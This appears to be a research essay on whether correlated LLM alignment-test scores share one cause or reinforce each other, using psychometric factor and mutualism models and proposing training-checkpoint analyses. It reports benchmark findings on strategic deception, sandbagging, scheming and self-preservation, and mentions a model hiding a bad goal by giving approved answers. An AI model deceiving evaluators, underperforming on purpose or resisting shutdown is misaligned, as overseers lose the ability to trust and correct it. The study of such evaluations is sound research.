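# Using training checkpoints to test whether correlated AI behaviours share one cause or reinforce each other

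## Correlated behaviours and two explanations for them

People who test large language models for safety usually use a battery of separate tests for things such as honesty, resistance to manipulation and willingness to accept correction. Scores within a battery often correlate, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the rest. One explanation is that a single underlying variable, such as a goal the model acquired in training, drives all of the behaviours. Another is that the behaviours are separate tendencies that strengthened one another during training. Scores from a single moment may fit both explanations equally well. Psychologists had the same problem with human intelligence tests and turned to data on how children develop. The counterpart for language models is the series of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

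*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reports such correlations across 24 models from nine developers. Petrova and Burden tested the models on 904 scenarios that put them under pressure, often over several turns of conversation. In one, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and answers each objection by citing more impressive credentials. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility (acceptance of human correction and shutdown) and scheming. Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the 24 models tested, graded the responses from 1 (exactly the failure under test) to 5 (exemplary). One dimension accounted for 60.2% of the variance in the resulting table of behaviours by models, and the next largest for 7.8%. Petrova and Burden concluded that alignment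 has a general factor, comparable to the one in human intelligence.

### From correlations to a general factor

Each correlation is calculated across the 24 models. For example, the correlation (r) between deception and boundary erosion (giving way to requests that get worse step by step) is close to 1 if models that score high on one also score high on the other, close to 0 if the scores are unrelated, and negative if models that score high on one score low on the other. This pair had the highest correlation in the battery, 0.936. The mean across all 666 pairs of the 37 behaviours was 0.540.

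A positive manifold is a set of test scores in which every pair correlates positively. The battery does not quite meet this strict definition, because 95.3% of the correlations were positive and about thirty were not.

The general factor summarises what all the scores share. Petrova and Burden computed it by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. A behaviour's loading is its correlation with that sum. Strategic deception had the highest loading, at 0.963, and sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, had the lowest positive one, at 0.232.

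The general factor adds little to what the correlations already show. If p standardised tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value r, the total variance is p, and the first dimension accounts for 1 + (p − 1)r of it. With 37 tests and r = 0.54, that is 20.4 out of 37, or 55%. Petrova and Burden found 22.28 out of 37, or 60.2%. Most of the general factor's size therefore follows from the average correlation, whatever produced the correlations.

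Self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviours with a negative loading (−0.113), and the five lowest correlations in the battery all involve it. Petrova and Burden take the minus sign to mean that models with high general scores are less inclined to preserve themselves. But their sample rubric gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch, and on that scoring the sign would mean the opposite. It is safer to ignore the sign, because a loading of this size amounts to about 1% of shared variance. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found the same exception with a different method. They took three base models, used prompting or further training to raise one trait at a time, and factor-analysed the 73 to 89 altered versions of each model. The 19 traits yielded three factors, where Petrova and Burden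 had found one, and self-preservation again belonged to none of them, with a loading of −0.07 on the closest.

Petrova and Burden warn that their sample is small. With fewer models than behaviours, they could not compute the usual checks on whether data suit this kind of analysis, and they say that the factor structure may not be stable. Random data of the same shape would rarely give a first dimension above 5.34, far below the observed 22.28, so some large shared dimension very probably exists. The individual loadings are less reliable. Small sets of models can mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety tests in seven models, but +0.02 once they had eighteen. Petrova and Burden's 24 models are also not independent cases, because they come from only nine developers, and models from one company share data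 and training methods.

Other test batteries show a much weaker general factor. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found a mean correlation of only 0.107. The first dimension explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% for shuffled scores. The researchers still interpret this as evidence of shared behavioural tendencies. Results on pairs of safety tests can also be negatively correlated. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), models' abilities on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, correlate at −0.56 with their abilities on another safety benchmark.

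Part of the gap may come from grading. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models across dozens of benchmarks. They could predict the correlation between two benchmarks better from whether both used a language model as judge than from whether both claimed to measure the same thing. Petrova and Burden used one such judge throughout, so a model whose manner happens to score well with it could gain on all 37 behaviours at once. They compared the judge's scores with those of human raters on 50 transcripts, finding a correlation of 0.84, and with those of judges from two other developers on a larger set, finding correlations of 0.72 and 0.77. These results are strong evidence that the judge doesn't favour models from its own family, but weaker evidence against a bias that all such judges share.

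### Why a general factor does not establish a single cause

The argument is old in the study of human intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts how Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that scores on quite different mental tests correlate positively, and proposed a single variable, g, to explain the correlation. In people, this general factor usually accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variance.

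Language models also have a general factor for ability. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Every correlation between tests was positive, with a mean of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a later analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, it accounted for 75%.

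Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, treat g as well established as an index of the positive correlations between cognitive tests, but not as a real quantity in the mind or brain. Researchers have proposed mental speed, working memory and brain size, among others, as that quantity, but none has won general acceptance. The paper quotes the statistician David Bartholomew, who granted that one would expect positive correlations if g existed but added that this "leaves open the possibility that some other mechanism could have produced the correlation".

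Even if correlated behaviours share a single cause, it may not be the interesting one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in language-model benchmarks is largely a proxy for model size. In alignment, capability could similarly account for about half the variance in Petrova and Burden's general factor, which correlates at 0.72 with a general index of capability. They also concede that developers may apply similar training to many objectives at once, in which case the factor would reflect how much of that training each model received.

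### The two accounts

The common-cause explanation is that one underlying variable drives all the correlated behaviours, and they don't directly influence each other. In a primary school, for example, children with bigger shoes read better because they tend to be older, but shoe size itself has no effect on reading. Similarly, training might give a language model a drive to get high marks from graders, which leads it to flatter, conceal errors and rig tests.

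In the mutualism account, behaviours correlate because separate tendencies strengthen one another during development, without a common underlying variable. Van der Maas and colleagues, who put the idea into equations, introduce it with lakes. Suppose a survey of small lakes finds that the good ones do better on every measure, from water quality to the variety of plants and animals. An ecologist could explain this without a hidden variable for overall lake quality. Clear water lets plants grow, and the plants help keep the water clear, so a lake that improves on one measure tends to improve on others. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that real lakes also contain competition and would show a less tidy pattern. Their example from the mind is short-term memory, which helps a child develop better strategies for thinking, while those strategies make memory more efficient. In a language model,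 flattery and shading the truth might reinforce each other in the same way. Flattering more often would require the model to shade the truth, and shading the truth easily would make its flattery more convincing, so rewarding either behaviour would strengthen both.

A third possibility, sampling theory, is that each test draws on many small, unrelated processes, and scores correlate because different tests share some of them. Critics object that some very narrow tests load heavily on the general factor, and that brain damage can impair one ability while leaving the rest intact.

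Interpreting a general factor as evidence of a single goal requires two assumptions that the common-cause account does not. The first is that the shared variable is a goal, although size, capability, a developer's spending on safety training and the judge's taste are also common causes. The second is that correlations across 24 different models reflect something inside a single model, which is where a goal would be if there is one. A developer who trains hard against deception probably trains hard against manipulation too, and that alone would correlate the scores across developers, even if the two behaviours were unrelated within any one model.

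The self-preservation result fits poorly with the single-goal reading. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay in operation, so if a bad goal caused the low end of the general factor, self-preservation should be among the behaviours that load most heavily, but it barely loads at all. This counts against the reading, though not decisively, because the sample scenario is only a question about whether the model would like its kill switch removed, and a model concealing a bad goal could be expected to give the approved answer.

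Which account is correct matters for training. Petrova and Burden suggest that, if alignment behaviours cohere, training on one may improve the others. On the common-cause account, this works only if the training changes the shared variable, and training that only suppresses one behaviour leaves that variable unchanged. On the mutualism account, weakening one tendency reduces support for the others it used to strengthen, so the choice of tendency matters a good deal.

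### Checkpoints, runs and seeds

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. It is a working model, so testers can give it the same battery of tests as the finished one. Jagadeesh and colleagues do this on a small scale, plotting rates of misbehaviour on three kinds of evaluation against the training step. A run is one complete training of a model, and developers may keep a handful of checkpoints from it or hundreds.

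A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same data and design but different seeds produce models that differ only by chance. In the comparison with psychology, runs that differ only in their seed correspond to different people, and the checkpoints of one run correspond to one person at successive ages. Runs with different seeds form a cleaner population than 24 commercial models, which differ in size, data, developer and date, but training many of them is expensive. Hunter and colleagues had about 240 runs and used a single seed for each, which they list as a limitation.

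With checkpoints from several training runs, an investigator can examine three questions that finished models alone cannot answer. The first is when the correlations appear. In the model of van der Maas and colleagues, the processes start out uncorrelated and become correlated only as they interact. A common cause that is active from the start should instead produce correlations as soon as the tests can detect the behaviours.

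Another question is whether the correlations grow after they appear. We would expect this if the behaviours strengthen each other, but it can also happen under some conditions if they share a cause. The remaining question is which behaviour leads. If runs that are unusually prone to flattery at one checkpoint show a larger increase in deception than other runs by the next, flattery may be increasing deception. The investigator can also test whether deception increases flattery in the same way.

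## The two accounts as equations

The common-cause and mutualism accounts, written as equations, predict exactly the same correlations only in a special case. The equations also show in which cases scores from a single moment could distinguish the two accounts.

### The one-factor model

The common-cause account in its simplest form is the one-factor model. Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016), in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, write it as

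yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is a person's score on test i, and η (eta) is the person's value on the common factor. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is how strongly the factor affects that test. The specific part εᵢ includes measurement error and anything else particular to the test. The specific parts are independent of the factor and of one another, so any correlation between two tests must come from η.

If the scores and the factor all have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 correlate at 0.48. If sixteen tests all have loadings of 0.71, every pair correlates at about 0.5.

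This rule restricts the correlations that a single factor can produce. For any four tests, r₁₂ × r₃₄ must equal r₁₃ × r₂₄, because both are the product of the same four loadings. Their difference, called a tetrad, is therefore zero.

Van Bork and colleagues prove that having one factor also restricts partial correlations. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation that remains among people with the same scores on all the other tests. With one factor, it is always closer to zero than the plain correlation, because people with the same scores on the other tests differ less in the factor. But it never reaches zero, because a finite number of imperfect tests cannot measure the factor exactly.

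### The mutualism model

Van der Maas and colleagues took their equation from ecology, where Lotka-Volterra models describe how species affect each other's numbers. It is easiest to start with a single mental process, such as short-term memory, that develops without help. Its level x follows a logistic growth curve:

dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K)

The left side is the speed at which x changes. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and x grows in proportion to its own size, at the growth rate a. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. K is the resource limit, which Van der Maas and colleagues think of mainly as a biological constraint, such as the size or speed of the neural system that the process uses.

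The full model has W processes and adds a term for the help that each receives from the others:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The sum runs over all the other processes j. The number Mᵢⱼ is the strength with which process j helps process i, and the interaction matrix M is the table of all these numbers. Growth rates, resource limits and starting levels differ from person to person, but M is the same for everyone. Rearranging the equation makes the effect of the help easier to see:

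dxᵢ/dt = (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ)(Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ)

Process i now stops growing at Kᵢ plus the contribution from the other processes, instead of at Kᵢ alone. This limit rises as the other processes grow.

Growth ends when every process has reached its ceiling. In matrix form this means x* = K + Mx*, where x* is the list of final levels, and solving for x* gives

x* = (I − M)⁻¹K

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse can also be written as the sum I + M + M² + M³ and so on, which adds up a process's own resources, direct help, help that passes through one intermediary, and every longer route. Growth rates and starting levels do not appear in the solution. They affect how a person develops but not where the person ends up.

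The sum is finite only if the links are weak enough. With 16 processes and equal links, each link must be below 1/15, or about 0.067. Otherwise, the processes boost each other without limit.

Suppose the resource limits are uncorrelated across people, and let Ψ be the diagonal matrix of their variances. The covariances of the final levels are then

cov(x*) = (I − M)⁻¹Ψ(I − M)⁻¹′

where the prime marks a transposed matrix. Two processes are enough to see why correlations appear. If each helps the other with strength m, the final levels are (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²) and (K₂ + mK₁)/(1 − m²). Both limits enter both levels, so the levels correlate even though the limits do not. If the limits have equal variances, the correlation is 2m/(1 + m²), which reaches 0.5 when m is about 0.27. Van der Maas and colleagues prove the general result: if no link is negative and the system settles down, no covariance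 is negative either.

### Three simulated populations

Van der Maas and colleagues then simulated three populations of 1,000 people with 16 processes each, and recorded everyone's levels after growth had ended. The growth rates had a mean of 6, the resource limits a mean of 3, and the starting levels a mean of 0.05. (The main text of their paper lists these means in a different order from the caption of its growth plot. The caption must be right, because the plotted levels approach 12, which requires limits of about 3.)

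| Scenario | Resource limits K | Links M | Correlations between scores | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | uncorrelated | all 0 | near 0 | none |
| Shared resources | correlated at 0.5 | all 0 | near 0.5 | one |
| Mutualism | uncorrelated | all 0.05 | near 0.5 | one |

Without links, each process ends at its own limit, so the scores correlate as the limits do. The shared-resources scenario therefore represents the common-cause account. In the mutualism scenario nothing is shared at the start, but the final scores look almost the same. A one-factor model fits both populations, and every test loads highly in both.

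The result does not require uniform links. It held when van der Maas and colleagues drew the links at random with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so that about 5% were negative. It also held when they set many links to zero and when they gave each person a different M.

### Working out the mutualism scenario by hand

The matrix I − M has 1 on its diagonal and −0.05 everywhere else. If all 16 processes are one unit high, multiplying by this matrix gives 1 − 15 × 0.05 = 0.25 for each. If some are high and others low, so that the total is zero, the matrix multiplies every value by 1.05. The factors 0.25 and 1.05, by which the matrix shrinks or stretches these two kinds of pattern, are its eigenvalues.

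The final levels depend on the inverse, which multiplies the shared pattern by 1/0.25 = 4 and the differences between processes by 1/1.05 ≈ 0.95. Variances change by the squares of these numbers, so the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 16 times and about 0.91 times the variance of K. Mutual help greatly magnifies differences in people's overall resources and slightly evens out each person's strengths and weaknesses.

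Let each process have variance v and each pair of processes covariance c, both in units of the variance of K. The eigenvalue for the shared pattern is v + 15c = 16, and the eigenvalue for differences between processes is v − c = 0.907. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c = 0.943, so v = 1.850. The correlation between any two processes is c/v = 0.51, and the first dimension accounts for 54% of the variance.

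The average final level is 3/0.25 = 12, four times the average limit, so three quarters of each ability comes from its links to the others. The correlation is also sensitive to the strength of the links. The same calculation gives a correlation of only 0.26 for links of 0.04, but 0.87 for links of 0.06. If mutualism is the whole explanation of a correlation near 0.5, the links have to lie in a fairly narrow range, not far below the point at which ability grows without bound. This is a weakness of the theory, although some correlation between the resource limits would reduce it.

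The same formula can be applied to the 37 alignment behaviours that Petrova and Burden tested, which had a mean correlation of 0.54. If every pair had exactly that correlation, either mutual links of about 0.024 or a single factor with loadings of 0.73 would reproduce it. Under mutualism, about 85% of each behaviour's final level would come from the other behaviours.

### When the two models are equivalent

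In a footnote, van der Maas and colleagues point out that their mutualism scenario is statistically equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings. Both models imply the same covariance matrix and have two parameters. The mutualism model has the strength of the links and the variance of K, while the factor model has the loading and the variance of the specific parts. Either pair can produce any positive correlation. If the underlying variables are normally distributed, the two models imply the same entire distribution of scores, so testing more people would not help tell them apart.

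Partial correlations cannot separate them either. Under both models in the worked example, the correlation between two tests falls from 0.51 to about 0.06 among people with equal scores on the other fourteen. Researchers often draw partial correlations as a network and read the lines as influences. But *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (Waldorp and Marsman, 2020) proves that data from a one-factor model always produce a complete network, with a line between every pair of tests. A complete network is therefore not evidence that the tests influence each other.

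A similar equivalence holds for pass/fail data, which many safety tests produce. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) discusses the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism. Each variable in the model has two states, and positively linked variables tend to take the same state. The model is mathematically equivalent to a form of item response theory, in which hidden abilities set the probability of passing each item. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network with equal links between all items corresponds to a model with a single hidden ability. More complicated networks correspond to models with several hidden abilities.

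Some patterns of links are not equivalent to a single factor. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of a circle. If each of the 16 processes receives help only from its two neighbours, at a strength of 0.375 each, the total help is the same as before. The covariance formula then gives correlations of 0.75 between neighbours, 0.47 between processes two steps apart, and 0.02 between processes on opposite sides. All of these are positive, and the first dimension still accounts for 29% of the variance, but no single factor could produce them. For two neighbours and the two processes directly opposite them, a single factor would make the product of the two correlations between neighbours equal to the product of the two correlations between opposites. In the circle, the first product is 0.56 and the second is less than 0.001.

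The circle also breaks the rule for partial correlations. Processes two steps apart have a plain correlation of 0.47 but a partial correlation of −0.11, and those further apart have a partial correlation of exactly zero. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2019) uses differences like these in a statistical test to distinguish one-factor models from sparse networks, in which many pairs have no direct link.

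Links can also be stronger within groups of processes than between them. Van der Maas and colleagues divided the 16 processes into four groups of four, with links of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups, which gives correlations of about 0.25 and 0.13. They could reject models with one, two or three factors, but a model with four fitted well. The four factors also correlated with one another, and a model with one general factor above them fitted too. Scores on real intelligence tests show this kind of hierarchy.

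Rosell-Tarragó, Cozzo and Díaz-Guilera (2018), in *A complex network framework to model cognition*, tried other arrangements in a closely related growth model. Their simulated people all had the same resource limits and differed only in their pattern of links. Positive correlations appeared in every type of network tested. One factor described the scores when the links were placed at random, and four factors did when the links formed four clusters. No simple factor model seemed suitable when a few processes had far more links than the rest.

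Checking the fit of a one-factor model may not show whether the behaviours share one cause or reinforce each other. The two accounts are exactly equivalent only if the links are equal, which van der Maas and colleagues themselves call not very plausible. The psychologist Gilles Gignac similarly objected that mutual influences would be very unlikely to fall into just the pattern that a single factor can describe. Van der Maas and a colleague replied that his main premise was wrong. Their simulations with random links partly support them, since moderately uneven links still gave results close to those of a single factor.

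A poor fit would not decide the question either, because a defender of common causes can add more of them, and a hierarchy of factors describes the grouped pattern above just as well. The mutualism account is at least as flexible. Sixteen processes have 240 possible links but only 120 correlations, and Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours have 1,332 possible links but only 666 correlations. Many versions of M will therefore fit the same data unless theory or experiments rule most of them out. With only 24 models, sampling error would also hide all but the largest departures from a single factor.

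### What "cause" means in each account

In the common-cause account, people's scores differ because they differ in η. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare this to a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings rise and fall together because the temperature changes. A factor analysis of the readings would recover the temperature. In the mutualism account, the general factor is like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but does not make them succeed or fail. The causes are the influences that processes within each person have on one another.

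A factor model can fit the data well even if the factor only summarises the scores and does not cause them. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) distinguishes a "basic" factor model, which only describes the correlations, from a "structural" one. In the structural model, anything outside the battery that affects the scores must act through the factor, and the scores do not affect anything later. Researchers often check the basic model and then assume the structural one.

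Under the structural model, groups that differ on a variable from outside the battery, such as model size, must differ on each behaviour in proportion to its loading. An investigator can test this with data from a single moment. Suppose honesty has a loading of 0.8 and resistance to manipulation has one of 0.4. If large models score 0.6 standard deviations above small ones on honesty, they should score 0.3 above them on resistance to manipulation. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied a test of this kind to a life-satisfaction questionnaire and later deaths among its respondents, and found strong evidence against a single structural factor. Such a result counts against one common cause but does not establish mutualism, because the outside variable might affect the behaviours separately, without any influence between them.

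In the mutualism account, M cannot explain why one person scores higher than another, because it is the same for everyone. The differences come from the resource limits. For the scenario with equal links of 0.05, the final levels are

xᵢ = 0.95Kᵢ + 0.19S

where S is the sum of all 16 limits. This looks like the one-factor equation, with S as the factor, 0.19 as the loading and 0.95Kᵢ as the specific part. S even predicts a person's average score perfectly. But Kᵢ is one of the numbers that make up S, so the two parts of the equation are not independent, as a factor model requires.

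S also does not measure any single thing in the person. One person may have a high total because of exceptional memory resources, another because of exceptional language resources, and a third because no limit is especially low. On the common-cause account, people with the same general ability have the same amount of one quantity, which researchers could in principle find and measure. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore say that the best way to refute their model would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. They presumably mean a single measured quantity, since under their own model a sum over all the resources would also correlate perfectly with g.

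Loadings also have different meanings under the two accounts. In a common-cause model, a high loading means that the factor strongly affects the test. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated one population in which the sixteenth process strongly influenced all the others, and another in which all the others strongly influenced it. The sixteenth process had the highest loading in both populations. Strategic deception had the highest loading in Petrova and Burden's battery. On the mutualism account, this could mean that it promotes the other behaviours or that it largely results from them.

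### Later network models

The 2017 paper by van der Maas, Kan and colleagues combines mutualism with several other explanations. Each test may draw on more than one ability, as in sampling theory. Some abilities, such as working memory, may have more links than others, and would then correlate very highly with the general factor without being its only cause. The model also includes the environment. A child who does well at something may receive better training and then improve further.

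Links in later models can be sparse and weak. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* notes that they can also be stronger in one direction than the other, or run in one direction only. This is more realistic than 240 identical links, but it allows more possible models.

Researchers have also fitted networks to real test scores. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues compared three models of the WAIS-III, a widely used intelligence test for adults. A network with the statistically insignificant links removed fitted better than both the test's standard factor model and a hierarchical model with g at the top. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* cites two more studies, by Kan and colleagues, in which a network fitted intelligence data better than models with a general factor.

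These results count against the particular factor models compared, but they are weak evidence for mutualism. A network gains some advantage when the links to drop are chosen using the same data that is used to judge its fit. More importantly, the links in such a network are symmetrical and come from scores at one moment, so they cannot show whether vocabulary helped reasoning develop, reasoning helped vocabulary, or something outside the battery affected both.

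## When correlations appear and whether they grow

A common cause should produce correlations from the start, while mutualism should make them grow from near zero, so when correlations appear and whether they grow seems to distinguish the two accounts. Gignac (2014) tested the mutualism account of intelligence this way in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, and other psychologists have applied the same reasoning to behaviour problems in children.

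However, the prediction does not follow from the two accounts. When van der Maas and colleagues simulated development, correlations rose in the common-cause population too. Under mutualism, they could rise and then fall, or stay almost constant for most of development.

### Simulated growth curves

Psychologists use "integration" for a rise in the correlations among abilities during development, and "differentiation" for a fall. Van der Maas and colleagues measured both with the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which rises and falls with the average correlation. They also calculated how much of the variation between people at each moment came from growth rates (a), resource limits (K) and starting levels (x₀).

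In their common-cause population, the shared cause is present from the start but has almost no effect on the scores until later. Early in development, no process is near its limit, so a person's scores depend on where each process started and how fast it grows. These are unrelated across processes, so the scores are too. As the processes approach their limits, K becomes the main source of variation and its correlations appear in the scores. The eigenvalue rises throughout development.

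In the mutualism population with uncorrelated limits and links of 0.05, the eigenvalue rises to a peak and then falls. Van der Maas and colleagues say the peak occurs because the influence of the growth rates declines before the influence of the limits increases. With these links, differences among one person's processes even out about four times as fast as differences between people's average levels. In mid-growth, people therefore differ mainly in how far along they are, and someone who is ahead on one process tends to be ahead on all of them. This lead disappears as the others catch up, and the final scores depend only on the limits and the links.

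The table gives approximate correlations for both populations, derived from the model's equations by assuming that differences between people are small. Van der Maas and colleagues did not publish these figures.

| Average level as a share of its final value | 10% | 50% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause: limits correlated at 0.5, no links | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
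| Mutualism: uncorrelated limits, links of 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Here the mutualism population has substantial correlations well before the common-cause population does, which is the reverse of the simple prediction.

Van der Maas and colleagues doubted that human development contains such a long period of integration. They thought the safest reading of the evidence was a short early rise followed by a stable general factor, and they reproduced this pattern by raising the strength of the links to 0.065. Integration then ends before the average level visibly starts to climb, because links this strong align the processes almost at once. After that, people differ almost entirely in their overall levels, whether the differences come from a or from K.

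This version produces far higher correlations than those between real intelligence tests. Links of 0.065 are just below the point at which growth has no limit (0.067), and the formula for the final levels gives a correlation of 0.99 between every pair of processes. The average ability would also end at 40 times its own resource limit. The simulation therefore shows that mutualism can produce an early and stable general factor, but not one of realistic size when the links are equal and the limits are unrelated. Weaker links combined with some correlation among the limits might do better, but that would mix the two accounts.

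Other assumptions change the curves too. Growth rates might correlate because children share a home environment early in life, and van der Maas and colleagues found that such a correlation makes the rise and fall more pronounced. The peak also comes later in people of low ability. In another simulation, the links became more unequal over time while their average stayed the same, so some processes came to compete. Describing the data then took more and more factors. Studies of similar data can reach opposite conclusions about whether abilities are integrating if one uses the eigenvalue and another uses the number of factors.

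### Common causes that start early, grow or form late

The common-cause account leaves open when the cause begins to act. Suppose a factor contributes variance φ to every score, and each score also has specific variance ψ. The correlation between any two scores is then φ/(φ + ψ), so how it changes over time depends on how φ and ψ change.

A common cause that acts from the start gives a flat correlation curve. In the growth model, the curve is flat if the cause affects starting levels and growth rates as well as limits. If all three correlate at 0.5 across processes, the scores correlate at about 0.5 throughout training. The simple prediction holds only for this kind of common cause.

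Correlations rise during training if the variance of the shared cause, φ, grows while the specific variance, ψ, stays fixed. With ψ at 1, increasing φ from 0.25 to 1 and then to 4 raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.50 and then to 0.80. The specific variance may also grow, for example because people practise different skills. If it grows at the same rate as φ, the correlations stay constant, and if it grows faster, they fall.

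When a shared cause forms late, such as a goal that a language model acquires halfway through training, the correlations among the behaviours it affects are near zero at first and then all rise in the same period. The rise might look like a step if the checkpoints are closely spaced. With only a few checkpoints, it would be hard to distinguish from the gradual build-up that mutualism predicts.

If correlations are already at their final strength at the first test, that is evidence against slow mutualism, but not against mutualism that ended before testing began. Correlations that grow over time are compatible with both mutualism and a shared cause.

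### A sharper test

The pattern of correlations across pairs of behaviours is more informative than their average. The test below follows from the two models, but none of the studies described in this section has run it.

With a single factor, the covariance between behaviours i and j at time t is

covᵢⱼ(t) = λᵢλⱼφ(t)

As long as the loadings stay the same, growth in the factor's variance, φ, multiplies every covariance by the same number, so their ratios do not change. If two behaviours have loadings of 1, two others have loadings of 0.5, and the specific variances are all 1, the covariance of the strong pair is always four times that of the weak pair. The ratio of their correlations stays roughly fixed only while the correlations are small, because the factor also adds to each behaviour's variance. If φ grows from 0.1 to 4, the strong pair's correlation rises from 0.09 to 0.80 and the weak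 pair's from 0.02 to 0.50. A single factor with constant loadings therefore predicts fixed ratios for covariances but not for correlations. For correlations, an investigator can use the tetrad rule, r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄, which holds at every checkpoint under a single factor, even if the loadings change.

When mutualism has few links, correlations appear in a different sequence. In a chain of four behaviours, A–B–C–D, each behaviour influences only its neighbours. Suppose they start uncorrelated with equal variances, and each neighbour adds m times its own level to a behaviour's rate of change. This leaves out the limits on growth, which matter little at first. After a short time t, the covariance is about 2mt between neighbours and about 2(mt)² between behaviours two steps apart, because A can affect C only after it has affected B.

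| mt | Neighbours (A and B) | Two steps apart (A and C) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 5 |

Directly coupled pairs correlate first, and the others can catch up a long way. In the circle of 16 processes that van der Maas and colleagues describe, processes two steps apart end with more than half the correlation of neighbours. The early measurements are therefore the most useful. The tetrad rule also fails badly then. When mt is 0.10, the product of the A–B and C–D correlations is about 0.04, while the product of the A–C and B–D correlations is about 0.0004.

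The test cannot detect mutualism when all the links are equal, because all pairs then rise together, as they do with a single factor. A staggered rise would not prove mutualism either, because two or more common causes that form at different times could also produce it. The evidence would be better if investigators said in advance which pairs should be directly coupled, and why. They would also need a large sample, because the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√N. With about 400 people, or 400 training runs, a correlation of 0.10 is two standard errors from zero.

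### False trends

Correlations between test scores can rise or fall even when the correlations between the underlying abilities stay the same. Van der Maas and colleagues say problems like this partly explain why a century of research on integration and differentiation has produced inconsistent results.

One source of false trends is rising reliability. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that is not measurement error. Errors weaken correlations according to the formula

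observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation is 0.60 at every age, but both tests have a reliability of 0.3 in young children and 0.9 in older ones, the observed correlation rises from 0.18 to 0.54, which looks just like integration. Behaviours are often hard to measure reliably when they first appear, so this artefact is most likely in the period that matters most for the comparison.

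Investigators can correct an observed correlation for unreliability by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, but when reliability is low, the result is very sensitive to the reliability estimates. With an observed correlation of 0.18, a reliability of 0.4 for both tests would imply a true correlation of 0.45, and a reliability of 0.2 would imply 0.90. The tetrad rule, which compares two products of correlations among four tests, doesn't need this correction. All four reliabilities enter both products equally and cancel, so unreliability cannot make a single factor look like a sparse network.

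Floors and ceilings have a similar effect. When a test is too hard or too easy, most people score at the bottom or top of the scale, where their scores cannot show how they differ. Suppose that two normally distributed tendencies always correlate at 0.60 and that a pass/fail test measures each of them. The results correlate at about 0.22 when 2% of people pass each test, 0.41 when half pass, and 0.22 again when 98% pass. As pass rates increase, the measured correlation rises (integration) and then falls (differentiation), even though the underlying correlation stays constant. Van der Maas and colleagues obtained the same curve from mutualism with links of 0.05.

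Changes in the test battery can also create an apparent trend. Studies often measure the general factor by omega hierarchical (ωₕ), the share of the variance in the total score that the factor accounts for. ωₕ increases with the number of tests because the general factor's contributions add up in the total, while measurement errors and influences specific to each test partly cancel. If a single factor makes every pair of tests correlate at 0.5, ωₕ is 0.80 for four tests and 0.91 for ten. Test batteries for toddlers tend to be shorter than those for older children, which is enough to make the general factor seem to strengthen with age.

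Finally, a test may come to measure something different. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way on every occasion. Researchers check part of this by testing whether a factor model fits much worse when its loadings must be equal across occasions than when they can differ. In *The Structure of Psychopathology in Adolescence*, a study of young Europeans from age 14 to 16, the loadings on a general factor of mental-health problems became stronger for anxiety and depression, and for tobacco and drug use.

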